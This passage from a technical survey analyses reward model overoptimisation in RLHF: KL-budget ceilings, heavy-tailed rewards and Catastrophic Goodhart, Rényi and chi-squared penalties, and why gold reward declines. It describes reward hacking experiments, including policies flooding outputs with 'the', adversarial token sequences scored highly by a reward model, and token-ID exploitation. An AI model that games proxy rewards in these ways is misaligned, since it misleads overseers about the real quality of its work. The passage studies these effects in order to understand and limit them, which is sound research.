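Accuracy, the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, doesn't determine either cost. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give all likely responses nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that training on such a model can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training on a much less accurate one raises it quickly. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. In some experiments, training on a proxy with higher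 variance gave better results than training on the true reward itself.

Multiplying every proxy reward by 10 multiplies the proxy gain at each K by 10, but the policies on the frontier stay the same, and so does the gold reward at each K. The rescaling changes the τ that produces each policy and, in practice, the speed of training. It doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the ranking. Stretching the scale by different amounts on different prompts does change the frontier's policies, because it shifts KL towards the prompts whose scores have become more spread out, whether or not the gold reward varies more there.

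Razin and colleagues show that the same reward model can separate one policy's responses clearly but barely distinguish another's, so σ depends on both the reward model and the reference policy. The reward variance can also fall during optimisation. In the integrals for the frontier, V sets the rate at which the gain grows, so the gain levels off once the tilted policy's responses all have nearly the same reward.

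### Testing the fitted laws

The ceiling applies to gold reward as well as proxy reward, because the proof holds for any policy, including one optimised for a different score. It requires only that the gold reward be sub-Gaussian under the reference policy. We can therefore use the ceiling to test the laws that Gao and colleagues fitted.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" normalises gold reward to unit variance. Its best-of-n form, d(α − βd) with d = √KL, has slope α at the origin. If gold rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 on every prompt, the ceiling is √2 × d, so α should not exceed about 1.41. Best-of-n reaches only about 91% of that ceiling at small n, so the expected limit on α is about 1.3 even for a perfect proxy.

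However, the total reward variance is the sum of the average variance within a prompt and the variance between the mean rewards of different prompts. Optimisation can exploit only the first, since a policy affects the responses but not the prompts. If half of the total variance lies between prompts, the ceiling on α falls from 1.41 to 1.0. An α between 1.0 and 1.41 would then be too high, even though it is below the ceiling calculated from the total variance.

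The test needs only the position and height of a curve's peak. Since α = 2R*/d*, the limit on α implies that

R* ≤ √(K*/2)

when the within-prompt variance is 1. A best-of-n curve of the fitted form that peaks at 4 nats can therefore gain at most 1.41 standard deviations, half of what the ceiling alone would allow at that K. A higher peak would point to heavy reward tails, a problem with the scaling or a poor fit near the origin.

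The reinforcement learning form, d(α − β log d), must fail near zero whatever its coefficients, as long as β is positive. Its ratio of gain to d grows without limit as d shrinks, whereas the ceiling keeps that ratio at or below √2 σ. Gao and colleagues suspected such a failure, and the ceiling shows where it begins:

d < exp((α − √2 σ)/β).

For the earlier illustrative curve that peaks at 100 nats with a gain of one standard deviation, α is 0.33 and β is 0.1. The formula exceeds the ceiling only below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats with σ = 1, and below about 0.0005 nats with a within-prompt standard deviation of 0.5. The failure is certain, but it occurs at values far too small to affect a practical choice of K.

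At large K, measured gains are far below the ceiling. In the runs by Wang and colleagues with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, gold reward rose by about 1.2 standard deviations, and K ended at 112 nats or more. The ceiling at 112 nats is 15 standard deviations, or 10.6 if half the variance lies between prompts. Errors in the proxy explain only part of the shortfall. At most 66% of the proxy gain had no matching gold gain, so the proxy gain in these runs was no more than about 3.5 standard deviations. The ceiling is therefore too loose to predict what a training run will achieve, though it can rule out impossible claims.

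### Local geometry or rate–distortion theory?

At small K, the gain in mean reward grows as the square root of K because KL is quadratic near its minimum and mean reward is linear in the policy's probabilities. Many other divergences are also quadratic there. The KL divergence in the opposite direction gives the same first-order law, and for Gaussian rewards the two are equal along the whole frontier. A measured square root is therefore no evidence that K is acting as an information rate.

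For the classical Gaussian source, the reduction in error is proportional to the rate when the rate is low, so rate–distortion problems do not always start with a square-root relationship.

The difference comes from the starting distribution. In a simple example, the source and the fixed prior over reconstructions are both Gaussian with variance 1. At zero rate, the reconstruction is independent of the source, so the mean squared error is 2. Some reconstructions drawn from the prior are much closer to a given source value than others, and the variance of their squared error, averaged over source values, is 6. The law for dividing a budget over prompts then gives an error reduction of about √6 × √(2R) at small rates R, which is proportional to the square root of the rate.

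Now let the designer choose the prior's variance v as well. At zero rate the best choice is v = 0, so that every reconstruction equals the source's mean and the error is 1. With no spread among reconstructions, selection has nothing to work with. For a small rate R, the error is about

1 + v − 2√(2vR),

which is smallest at v = 2R, where it equals 1 − 2R. The improvement is now linear in the rate, in agreement with the classical curve. In RLHF the reference policy is fixed and its responses differ in reward from the start, so the square root appears.

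Rate–distortion theory is more useful when K is not close to zero. Its frontier holds at every K, with slope τ, and leads to a bound that no algorithm can exceed. The slope also determines how to divide KL among prompts, which the local argument for a single policy change does not settle. When the reference policy is reward-blind, the bound relates the attainable gold reward to the information in the preference data.

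## Reward tails: when a KL budget limits reward and when it does not

The ceiling σ√(2K) applies only to sub-Gaussian rewards, but the inequality behind it holds for any distribution of rewards. For every policy and every λ > 0,

gain ≤ (K + ψ(λ))/λ,

where ψ is the log moment generating function of the centred reward. A heavier upper tail makes ψ larger and the bound weaker. If ψ(λ) is infinite for every positive λ, the inequality sets no limit at all.

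### Bounded, Gaussian and exponential rewards

When rewards have a maximum, the frontier levels off. If the best response has probability p under the reference policy, the mean reward reaches its maximum at a KL of −log p nats. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, the mean never reaches 1, but for a KL budget K above about one nat it falls short by only about exp(−K − 1), so each further nat removes about 63% of the remaining shortfall.

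Besides the square-root ceiling for sub-Gaussian rewards, Mroueh gives a bound for sub-gamma rewards, whose upper tail can be as heavy as an exponential distribution's. They satisfy

ψ(λ) ≤ σ²λ²/(2(1 − cλ)) for 0 < λ < 1/c,

where a larger c allows a heavier tail. Setting u = λ/(1 − cλ), so that 1/λ = 1/u + c, turns the general inequality into

gain ≤ cK + K/u + σ²u/2.

The best choice of u gives

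gain ≤ σ√(2K) + cK.

The linear term is the larger of the two once K exceeds 2σ²/c².

For exponentially distributed rewards with standard deviation 1, the exact frontier is K = g − log(1 + g), where g is the gain. The table compares this frontier with those of two other distributions with the same standard deviation.

| K (nats) | Uniform | Gaussian | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
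| 1 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 1.71 | 2.83 | 5.94 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 4.47 | 12.61 |

The three frontiers are close together at 0.1 nats, so a measurement at small K says little about the tail.

With exponential rewards, a KL penalty and a KL budget are no longer interchangeable. The slope of the frontier at gain g is (1 + g)/g, which always exceeds 1. If the KL coefficient τ is 1 or less, each extra nat adds more to the reward than to the penalty, so the penalised objective has no maximum, whereas a budget still limits the gain.

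Wherever the tilted policy π* exists and both divergences are finite, its gain follows one formula whatever the tail. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that

gain = τ [KL(π*‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π*)].

For Gaussian rewards, the formula reduces to the square root. In the three-response example with τ = 1.44, both are 0.173 nats, which gives the gain of 0.5 found earlier.

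### Heavy tails

A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. For such a reward, no positive KL budget limits the gain in expected reward.

A discrete example shows why. Suppose the reference policy's responses score s with probability 1/s³ for each power of ten s from 10 upward, and score 0 otherwise. A score of 10 then has probability one in a thousand, and a score of 100 has probability one in a million. The mean reward is about 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Now suppose a new policy scores one chosen s with probability 10/s and otherwise behaves like the reference policy.

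| Score s | Reference probability | New probability | Gain | K (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 10 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.00029 |

The gain stays at 10 while K falls towards zero. Replacing 10/s with 1,000/s would raise the gain to 1,000, and a large enough s would still make K as small as we like.

If a score of about s has reference probability q, gaining M in this way takes roughly (M/s) log(1/q) nats. With a Gaussian tail, log(1/q) grows like s², so aiming for a higher score takes more nats. With an exponential tail, it grows like s, so the nats needed per unit of reward level off at a constant. With a heavy tail, it grows more slowly than s, so the nats needed approach zero as s increases.

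The policy in the last row departs from the reference policy about once in 100,000 responses, so someone who read 1,000 of its responses would have a 1% chance of seeing anything unusual. The problem would be easier to spot in a log of proxy rewards, where a single score of a million stands out. Training would have to find such responses first, and sampling from the reference policy would practically never produce one.

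### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this construction works for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean. For any target reward and any positive KL budget, some language model policy reaches the target within the budget.

They then write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error. If the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed while the gold reward is light-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward grows without limit as K goes to zero, while their gold reward ends no higher than under the reference policy. The claim about gold reward follows from the inequality at the start of this section, since a light-tailed reward can't move far when K is close to zero. The theorem needs these tail assumptions but doesn't require the error to be independent of the gold reward.

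The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that, under a KL penalty, K and proxy reward would more likely grow together, and gold reward might grow with them. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on K, because once most of the proxy reward comes from rare extreme responses, making those responses more extreme raises proxy reward more than improving ordinary ones does.

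Their positive result does need independence. If the gold reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and gold reward has no upper limit, lowering τ raises gold reward without limit. The reason is that exp(r/τ) splits into a factor for the gold reward and a factor for the error. When the two are independent, tilting towards large errors leaves the distribution of gold reward alone. (The argument requires the tilted policy to exist, which with exponential tails rules out small τ.)

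Gold reward may not keep rising even if the error averages zero at every level of gold reward. In the paper's counterexample, gold reward is a standard Gaussian. The error is Gaussian with variance 4 when gold reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from responses in that range with large errors, so gold reward levels off. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because responses at the top of the range need the smallest error to reach a given proxy score.

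The team made the errors heavy-tailed in two experiments. The first applied best-of-n to simulated scores, with up to 65,536 samples and an error whose standard deviation was usually half that of the gold reward. Gold reward rose steadily with n when the error was Gaussian. It rose and then fell when the error was lognormal or Student-t, with the decline usually starting between 100 and 1,000 samples. With the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, it never rose noticeably above zero.

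In the second, the team trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO, while a controller adjusted the KL penalty towards a target of 0.5. A reward model served as the gold reward, and the proxy added to it a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often "the" appeared. By the end of training, proxy rewards had passed a billion and the responses were full of "the". The team notes that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

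### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's on the Llama texts looked roughly Gaussian. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but random tokens poorly represent what a language model writes.

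Because sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score too highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, and its log-probability under the Llama model was −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would use 13.4 nats of KL to gain about 0.02 in average reward. In the heavy-tailed example, by contrast, a similar shift of probability uses little KL and gains a lot of reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so worse ones may exist.

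A model with a finite context can produce only finitely many responses, so its rewards are always bounded. In practice, what matters is whether the tail looks heavy over the range that optimisation can reach. A light-tailed proxy is evidence, but not proof, that the proxy's error is light-tailed.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate the frontier from samples, so they don't need to assume a tail class. They score responses from the reference policy, reweight them by exp(r/τ) and calculate the gain and K. About 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, though the estimates converged slowly at small τ, where a few high scores dominate. In their summarisation and safety tests, best-of-n came close to the estimated frontier, while PPO, DPO and GRPO (a method that compares several responses to the same prompt) fell well short.

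However, this method can't detect an unlimited frontier, because its estimate always levels off. Reweighting n samples can't give a K above log n (9.2 nats for 10,000 samples) or a mean above the best sampled score.

Standard reward model training doesn't rule out extreme errors either. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the error can grow without bound even when the training loss is at its minimum, because annotators record which response is better but not by how much. A reward difference of 10 implies a preference probability of 99.995%. If the annotator preferred the higher-scoring response, raising the difference to 1,000 would reduce the loss on that comparison by less than 0.0001.

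### Rényi budgets

A different divergence can restore a limit. The Rényi divergence of order a is

D_a(π‖π₀) = log E_ref[(π/π₀)ᵃ] / (a − 1).

The divergence of order a approaches the KL divergence as a approaches 1 and never decreases as a increases. For orders above 1, it penalises large probability ratios much more heavily than KL does. For orders below 1, it is never larger than KL, so bounding it can't limit reward that a KL budget leaves unlimited.

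Order 2 has a particularly simple bound. The gain equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between π/π₀ and the reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

gain ≤ σ√(exp(D₂) − 1),

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. This holds for any reward with finite variance. In the heavy-tailed example, a gain of 10 needs an order-2 divergence of at least 6.8 nats. The three policies in the table have divergences of 11.5, 13.8 and 18.4 nats, which rise as their K falls towards zero.

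Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove a bound for rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−xᶿ), apart from scale. Here θ = 2 corresponds to sub-Gaussian rewards, θ = 1 to exponential tails and θ below 1 to heavy tails. A finite Rényi budget of fixed order above 1 gives a finite limit on the gain. This limit grows roughly as the budget to the power 1/θ, so for θ = ½ it grows roughly as the square of the budget.

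The bound contains constants that don't vanish as the budget goes to zero, so it is uninformative for very light optimisation. It also doesn't apply to power-law tails such as 1/s³, which the order-2 bound covers. Neither bound guarantees that gold reward rises with the proxy.

The optimal policy also changes shape. Instead of weighting responses by exp(r/τ), a Rényi budget weights them by

(r − t)^(1/(a − 1)) if r > t, and by 0 otherwise,

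where the budget determines the threshold t. In the three-response example with a = 2 and t = 0, the policy drops A and gives B and C probabilities of ⅓ and ⅔. Its K is 0.75 nats, its mean proxy reward is 1.67 and its mean gold reward is 0.50. The exponentially tilted policy with the same K has a higher proxy reward, 1.76, but a gold reward of only 0.34, because it puts more probability on the overrated C. A different pattern of errors could reverse that comparison.

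Best-of-n limits the effect of heavy reward tails because it can't make any response more than n times as likely as before. Its chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) by Mroueh's formula, so the gain from best-of-16 is at most 2.7 standard deviations for any reward with finite variance. A KL budget of 1.84 nats, the KL divergence of best-of-16, does not guarantee such a limit.

### Testing Rényi penalties

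Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training a Qwen2.5-1.5B policy with GRPO against a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy reward model. A stronger 1.7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. They compared a KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, all with a coefficient of 1.

Common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the team made the tails heavier. They standardised the proxy scores and raised their absolute values to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 while keeping their signs. At the eighth power, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. The ranking of responses stays the same, but a few very high scores can dominate training.

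With the higher powers, gold reward under the KL penalty rose and then collapsed while proxy reward kept climbing. Under the Rényi penalties, gold reward rose and then levelled off. The team saw similar levelling when they added heavy-tailed noise instead, although they reported curves for that test only under Rényi penalties.

They also ran a test in which the heavy tails came from exploiting a reward model. They fed the policy's token IDs directly into a target reward model with a different vocabulary, so training could discover meaningless sequences with very high scores. Under a KL penalty, the target model's score kept rising, while a separate reward model's rating of the decoded text rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, both scores rose and levelled off.

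The KL and Rényi runs used the same coefficient, which complicates the comparison. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large as KL, so the Rényi runs carried a heavier penalty for the same change in policy. Some of their stability may come from staying closer to the reference policy, and a KL run with a larger coefficient might have avoided part of the collapse. A comparison at equal K or equal proxy reward would separate the effect of the heavier penalty from the effect of the divergence itself.

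### Chi-squared penalties

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue against relying on KL alone even when rewards are bounded. They worry that a reward model trained on the reference policy's responses may be inaccurate on the responses a new policy is more likely to generate.

The chi-squared divergence is E_ref[(π/π₀)²] − 1, or exp(D₂) − 1. (Huang and colleagues include a factor of ½.) The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality links it directly to the reward model's accuracy:

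mean error under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error under π₀.

Suppose that the responses scoring 1,000 in the heavy-tailed example have a true value of 0 and that all other scores are correct. The root-mean-square error under the reference policy is then only 0.032. The policy in the first row has √(1 + χ²) = 316, so the bound on its mean error is 10, which is exactly how much the proxy overrates it. This policy's K is only 0.15 nats, so a small K does not rule out an error of this size.

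A chi-squared penalty also keeps probability ratios smaller than a KL penalty does. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal KL-penalised policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/τ). With the penalty Huang and colleagues propose, the limit is about 1 + R/τ, up to a constant factor. For R = 1 and τ = 0.1, the two limits are about 22,000 and 11.

The χPO algorithm modifies DPO by replacing log(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀). The logarithm comes from a KL term, which χPO uses alongside the chi-squared penalty to keep every probability positive. A chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses zero probability, which breaks the formula that DPO relies on.

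On Reddit summaries, with a coefficient of 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO 55.8%, a difference well within the error bars. With a coefficient of 0.005 and four passes, χPO won 51.6% and DPO 0.5%. The two methods did about equally well at their best settings, but χPO was far less sensitive to a bad choice of settings. As in the Rényi experiment, χPO's extra term makes its penalty stronger at the same coefficient.

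### The case for keeping KL

The simplest defence of KL budgets is that developers can change the reward instead of the divergence. Clipping the reward to a fixed range makes it bounded, and a KL budget then limits the gain in both the proxy and any other bounded reward. Kwa and colleagues recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward for this reason, but warn that clipping can distort tasks in which extreme outcomes matter. A trading agent with clipped profits, for example, would receive the same reward for every loss beyond the lower limit, however large.

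KL penalties can also come with good statistical guarantees. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) gives a near-optimal guarantee for learning from a fixed dataset with a KL penalty. The data need to cover only one good policy rather than every policy the learner might consider. The method uses pessimism, meaning it lowers the estimated reward where the data are sparse. For a class of more strongly curved divergences, the paper's guarantee needs no pessimism.

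According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), comparable results for KL without pessimism require either data that cover all policies or a number of samples that can grow exponentially with 1/τ. Huang and colleagues' criticism therefore applies more to KL as the only safeguard than to KL combined with an estimate of uncertainty.

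KL is also easier to measure than chi-squared. Chi-squared averages squared probability ratios instead of their logarithms, so a few rare responses can dominate the average. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues estimated the Rényi divergence on only 16 of their 128 evaluation prompts.

Chi-squared guarantees also weaken quickly as K grows. With Gaussian rewards, the tilted policy has D₂ = 2K, so at 10 nats the factor √(1 + χ²) is about 22,000. D₂ is never smaller than K, so any policy that keeps this factor at 10 or below has a K of at most 4.6 nats. The runs by Wang and colleagues ended at 112 nats or more, where a chi-squared bound on the reward model's error is too loose to be useful.

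## Why gold reward turns down

Gold reward can fall even when all rewards have light tails and the policy has moved only a few nats from the reference, so heavy-tailed error can't be the whole explanation. For best-of-n and exact exponential tilting, the cause is how gold reward varies with the proxy score.

### Gold reward as an average over proxy scores

For one prompt, let m(r) be the mean gold reward of the reference policy's responses with proxy score r. Best-of-n and tilting both multiply a response's probability by a factor that depends only on its proxy score. They change how often each score occurs but leave the mix of responses at that score as it was. Therefore

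mean gold reward = average of m(r) over the optimised policy's proxy scores.

Raising n or lowering τ shifts these scores upwards. If m rises over the whole range of scores, gold reward rises too, so gold reward can fall only if m falls over some part of that range.

If gold and proxy rewards are jointly Gaussian under the reference policy, m is a straight line. Tilting then raises gold reward by ρσ√(2K), where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards and σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward. At ρ = 0.5, gold reward rises half as fast as it would if the developer optimised it directly, but it never turns down.

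Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, so ranks are more convenient than scores. With q for a response's rank, from 0 to 1, the winner's density found earlier, n qⁿ⁻¹, gives

mean gold reward = ∫₀¹ m(q) n qⁿ⁻¹ dq.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) uses a fixed pool of candidate responses to estimate this curve of true utility against score rank. The estimate needs labelled outcomes, but it stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the proxy scores.

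As n grows, the integral depends on an ever smaller share of top-ranked responses. With n = 50, the winner comes from the top 5% in 92% of cases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 60,000 generated summaries of one Reddit post. The true reward was set equal to the proxy except among the highest-scoring summaries, where it fell as the proxy rose. The experiment included a softer version of best-of-n that picks randomly among the n samples and favours higher scores. With the disagreement confined to the top 5%, a well-tuned soft version earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

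For exact tilting, the slope of mean gold reward with respect to 1/τ is the covariance between gold and proxy reward under the current tilted policy. Gold reward therefore peaks where that covariance reaches zero. At that point, the policy's responses with higher proxy scores no longer tend to have higher gold reward.

Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes for the true-reward curve: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline. Wahi illustrates two of them with a model that has five possible outputs and a starting mean true reward of 0.3085. In the first example, the proxy scores two rare, poor outputs too highly. True reward rises to about 0.680 under best-of-n and then falls towards 0.100, while under tilting it reaches about 0.666 before falling. In the second, the proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common, and both methods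 lower true reward from the start.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the curve can turn at most once for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose gold reward is 1 for responses ranked between 0.5 and 0.9 and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n then has a mean gold reward of

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

This rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45, then rises to 0.99 at n = 5,000. The theorem does hold when m has a single peak.

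### A worked example: quality and length

Suppose each response has a quality u and a length v, both measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. Under the reference policy they are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The rewards are

proxy = u + 0.5v and gold = u − v².

The proxy gives extra credit for length, while people dislike any departure from the usual length. Tilting a Gaussian variable by a linear reward shifts its mean without changing its variance. Here the mean of u rises by 1/τ and the mean of v by 0.5/τ, so

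K = ½(1/τ)² + ½(0.5/τ)² = 0.625/τ² and gold gain = 1/τ − 0.25/τ².

Substituting d = √K gives

gold gain = d(α − βd), with α = √1.6 ≈ 1.26 and β = 0.4.

This is exactly the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their best-of-n curves.

| τ | K (nats) | Rise in quality | Rise in length | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
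| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.33 | 5.6 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Gold reward peaks at K = 2.5 nats and τ = 0.5, with a gain of 1.0. At first the extra length does almost no harm, because the harm grows with the square of the shift while the benefit from quality grows in proportion to the shift. At the peak, quality accounts for 2 of the 2.5 nats and length for the other 0.5. If all 2.5 nats went into quality, the gold gain would be √5 ≈ 2.24.

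The function m(r) = 0.8r − 0.16r² − 0.8, where r is the proxy score, rises until r = 2.5 and then falls. Best-of-n has the same m as tilting but reaches a higher peak, about 1.16 near n = 60 (3.1 nats), because it narrows the spread of scores, which tilting leaves unchanged. Since m curves downwards around its maximum, a wider spread lowers its average. The fitted form with α = 1.315 and β = 0.376 isn't exact for best-of-n, but it reproduces the gains to within 0.01 at n = 4, 16, 100 and 1,000.

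The peak in gold reward also depends on how the reference policy's usual response length compares with the length people prefer. If people prefer responses one standard deviation longer than usual, gold reward becomes u − (v − 1)². Under tilting, α then doubles to 2.53, and the peak moves to 10 nats with a gain of 4. If they prefer responses one standard deviation shorter, α is zero and gold reward declines from the start. β is 0.4 in all three cases.

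### Why a trained network need not follow m(r)

Reinforcement learning changes weights that many responses share, and it learns only from the responses it happens to sample. Two responses with equal proxy scores can therefore end up with very different changes in probability. For a general policy,

mean gold reward = mean of m(r) + mean of (gold − m(r)),

with both means taken over the policy's own responses. The second term is zero for best-of-n and exact tilting. For a trained network it can take either sign.

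In the quality and length example, a policy can gain one unit of proxy reward by raising quality by 1, which adds 1 to gold reward, or by raising length by 2, which subtracts 4. Tilting to the same proxy gain adds 0.64 to gold reward. If training a network changes length more easily than quality, gold reward would be lower than m predicts, and this could happen even if m never fell.

This possibility is very general. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that when every stochastic policy is allowed, every imperfect proxy is hackable unless it or the true reward is constant. This is because mean reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, and if two linear functions aren't proportional, some direction raises one and lowers the other. Exact tilting avoids many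 of these directions because it reweights outputs with equal proxy scores by the same factor.

Restricting what a policy can change may help or hurt. Wahi also tried policies with a single adjustable parameter, confined to a bounded range. This limit kept true reward at 0.603 when the proxy overrated rare outputs. When the proxy overrated a common output, these policies could still exploit the error, and true reward fell to about 0.042 in one case.

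Rafailov and colleagues found that, in direct alignment methods, policies with less capacity or a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the objective for length changed the trade-off between K and win rate, but it didn't reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Length is therefore unlikely to be the only bad direction in a real model.

### The expansion for small changes

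The first two terms of the gold curve follow from the reference policy alone. Let g be gold reward and r proxy reward, with means ḡ and r̄, and let σ and γ be the proxy's standard deviation and skewness. Expanding the gold gain and K in powers of 1/τ and eliminating τ gives, for exact tilting,

gold gain ≈ αd − βd²,

α = √2 Cov(g, r)/σ,

β = 2γ Cov(g, r)/(3σ) − E_ref[(g − ḡ)(r − r̄)²]/σ².

In the quality and length example, the covariance is 1, σ is 1.118, γ is 0, and the last expectation is −0.5. These give α = 1.26 and β = 0.4 again.

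For a proxy with symmetric scores, β is positive if responses with extreme scores, high or low, tend to have below-average gold reward. Optimisation towards high scores never moves the policy towards the low extreme, so even the first correction depends partly on responses that don't matter later in optimisation.

This expansion doesn't justify a fit out to 10 nats. Any smooth curve is approximately a straight line plus a quadratic term near its starting point, so this form isn't evidence of a mechanism. The coefficients are also averages over ordinary responses. With Gaussian proxy scores, the tilted policy at 10 nats has a mean score 4.5 standard deviations above the reference mean, which about four in a million reference responses reach.

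The expansion can greatly overestimate the gold gain. Suppose the proxy is Gaussian with variance 1, and gold reward equals the proxy up to a score of 3 but is 0 above that. Only 0.13% of reference responses score above 3, so the coefficients are close to those of a perfect proxy, with α at 1.39 instead of 1.41 and β at 0.04 instead of 0. At 10 nats the expansion predicts a gold gain of 3.96, but the true gain is 0.18.

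The quality and length example doesn't have this problem because its proxy is Gaussian and m is exactly quadratic, so there are no further terms. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula also held for KL up to 10 nats. If their proxy scores were roughly Gaussian, m must have stayed close to a quadratic far into the upper tail. That would be an empirical property of their reward models, and other reward models may not have it.

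### The logarithmic form has no derivation

The reinforcement learning form, d(α − β log d), has no comparable derivation. The expansion above contains only powers of d, so it has no logarithmic term. Gao and colleagues chose the form by trial and error, and Rafailov and colleagues fitted it to win rates without deriving it. Aouad and colleagues' theoretical limit on gold reward grows as √K and then levels off, so it neither declines nor includes a logarithm.

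Wasted KL explains part of the difference between the two optimisers. It would account for a later peak under reinforcement learning, but not for a different formula. Suppose that a fixed share s of K goes into the same changes that tilting would make, and the rest goes into changes that affect neither reward. The curve keeps the form d(α − βd), but α is multiplied by √s and β by s. In the quality and length example, setting s to one tenth moves the peak from 2.5 to 25 nats and leaves its height at 1.0.

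The useful share would have to shrink as K grows to turn the quadratic form into the logarithmic one. Matching the two curves at equal fractions of their peak gain requires the share to be about 1.5 times its value at the peak when K is a quarter of the peak K, and about two thirds of that value when K is four times the peak K. Training might behave like this if it used up the easy improvements first, but this is a conjecture, and matching two curves is not evidence for it.

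### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Gao and colleagues interpret their coefficients with a taxonomy of Goodhart's law by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In its *regressional* form, the proxy equals gold reward plus independent noise, and selecting high scores selects partly for noise. If X is gold reward, Z is the noise and both are Gaussian with mean 0, then

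E[X | X + Z = r] = r Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

With equal variances, half of every increase in proxy reward is real. Gao and colleagues point out that gold reward would then rise indefinitely, so this effect alone can't explain their curves. Since proxy reward is roughly linear in d, they take the difference between its slope and α as a measure of regressional Goodhart.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves responses outside the reward model's training distribution, where its scores are less reliable. Gao et al. give the example of a reward model that was trained on data in which longer answers were always better, and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. They expect this effect to be mostly responsible for β. If so, the fall in β with larger reward models would mean that those models are more robust.

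The quality and length example fits this reading well. α is 1.26, which is 80% of the proxy's slope of 1.58, because length accounts for 20% of the proxy's variance and has no first-order relation to gold reward. Removing the v² term from gold reward leaves α unchanged and reduces β to zero.

This reading fails in nearby cases. When people prefer somewhat longer responses, α is 2.53, higher than the proxy's own slope, and the measure of regressional Goodhart becomes negative. β can also be positive when the proxy equals gold reward and there is no error. The general formula then reduces to β = −γσ/3, which is positive whenever the scores have negative skewness. In that case further reward takes more KL, but gold reward never falls, so the peak that the quadratic predicts doesn't exist.

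Independent noise can also stop gold reward from rising if it isn't Gaussian, for example if it has heavy tails. Gao and colleagues allow for this, concluding only that either the noise violates their assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect is present.

An experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives some support to the extremal explanation. It used reinforcement learning against rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. In a test outside the training distribution, a medical policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. A science policy's gold score fell by 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The damage was largest in tests outside the training distribution, as the extremal account predicts. The paper plots scores against training steps, so its curves don't test any formula in d.

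### Bounds that carry over from proxy to gold

Mroueh proves two results on how a limit on proxy gain becomes a limit on gold gain. The first concerns the tilted policy. Let e = r − g be the amount by which the proxy overestimates gold reward, with mean ē under the reference policy. Let π_g be the policy obtained by tilting towards gold reward at the same τ. Then

gold gain ≤ proxy gain − τ log E[exp((e − ē)/τ)],

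where the expectation is over responses from π_g. If the subtracted term is at least δ times KL(π_g‖π₀), and the proxy is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, then

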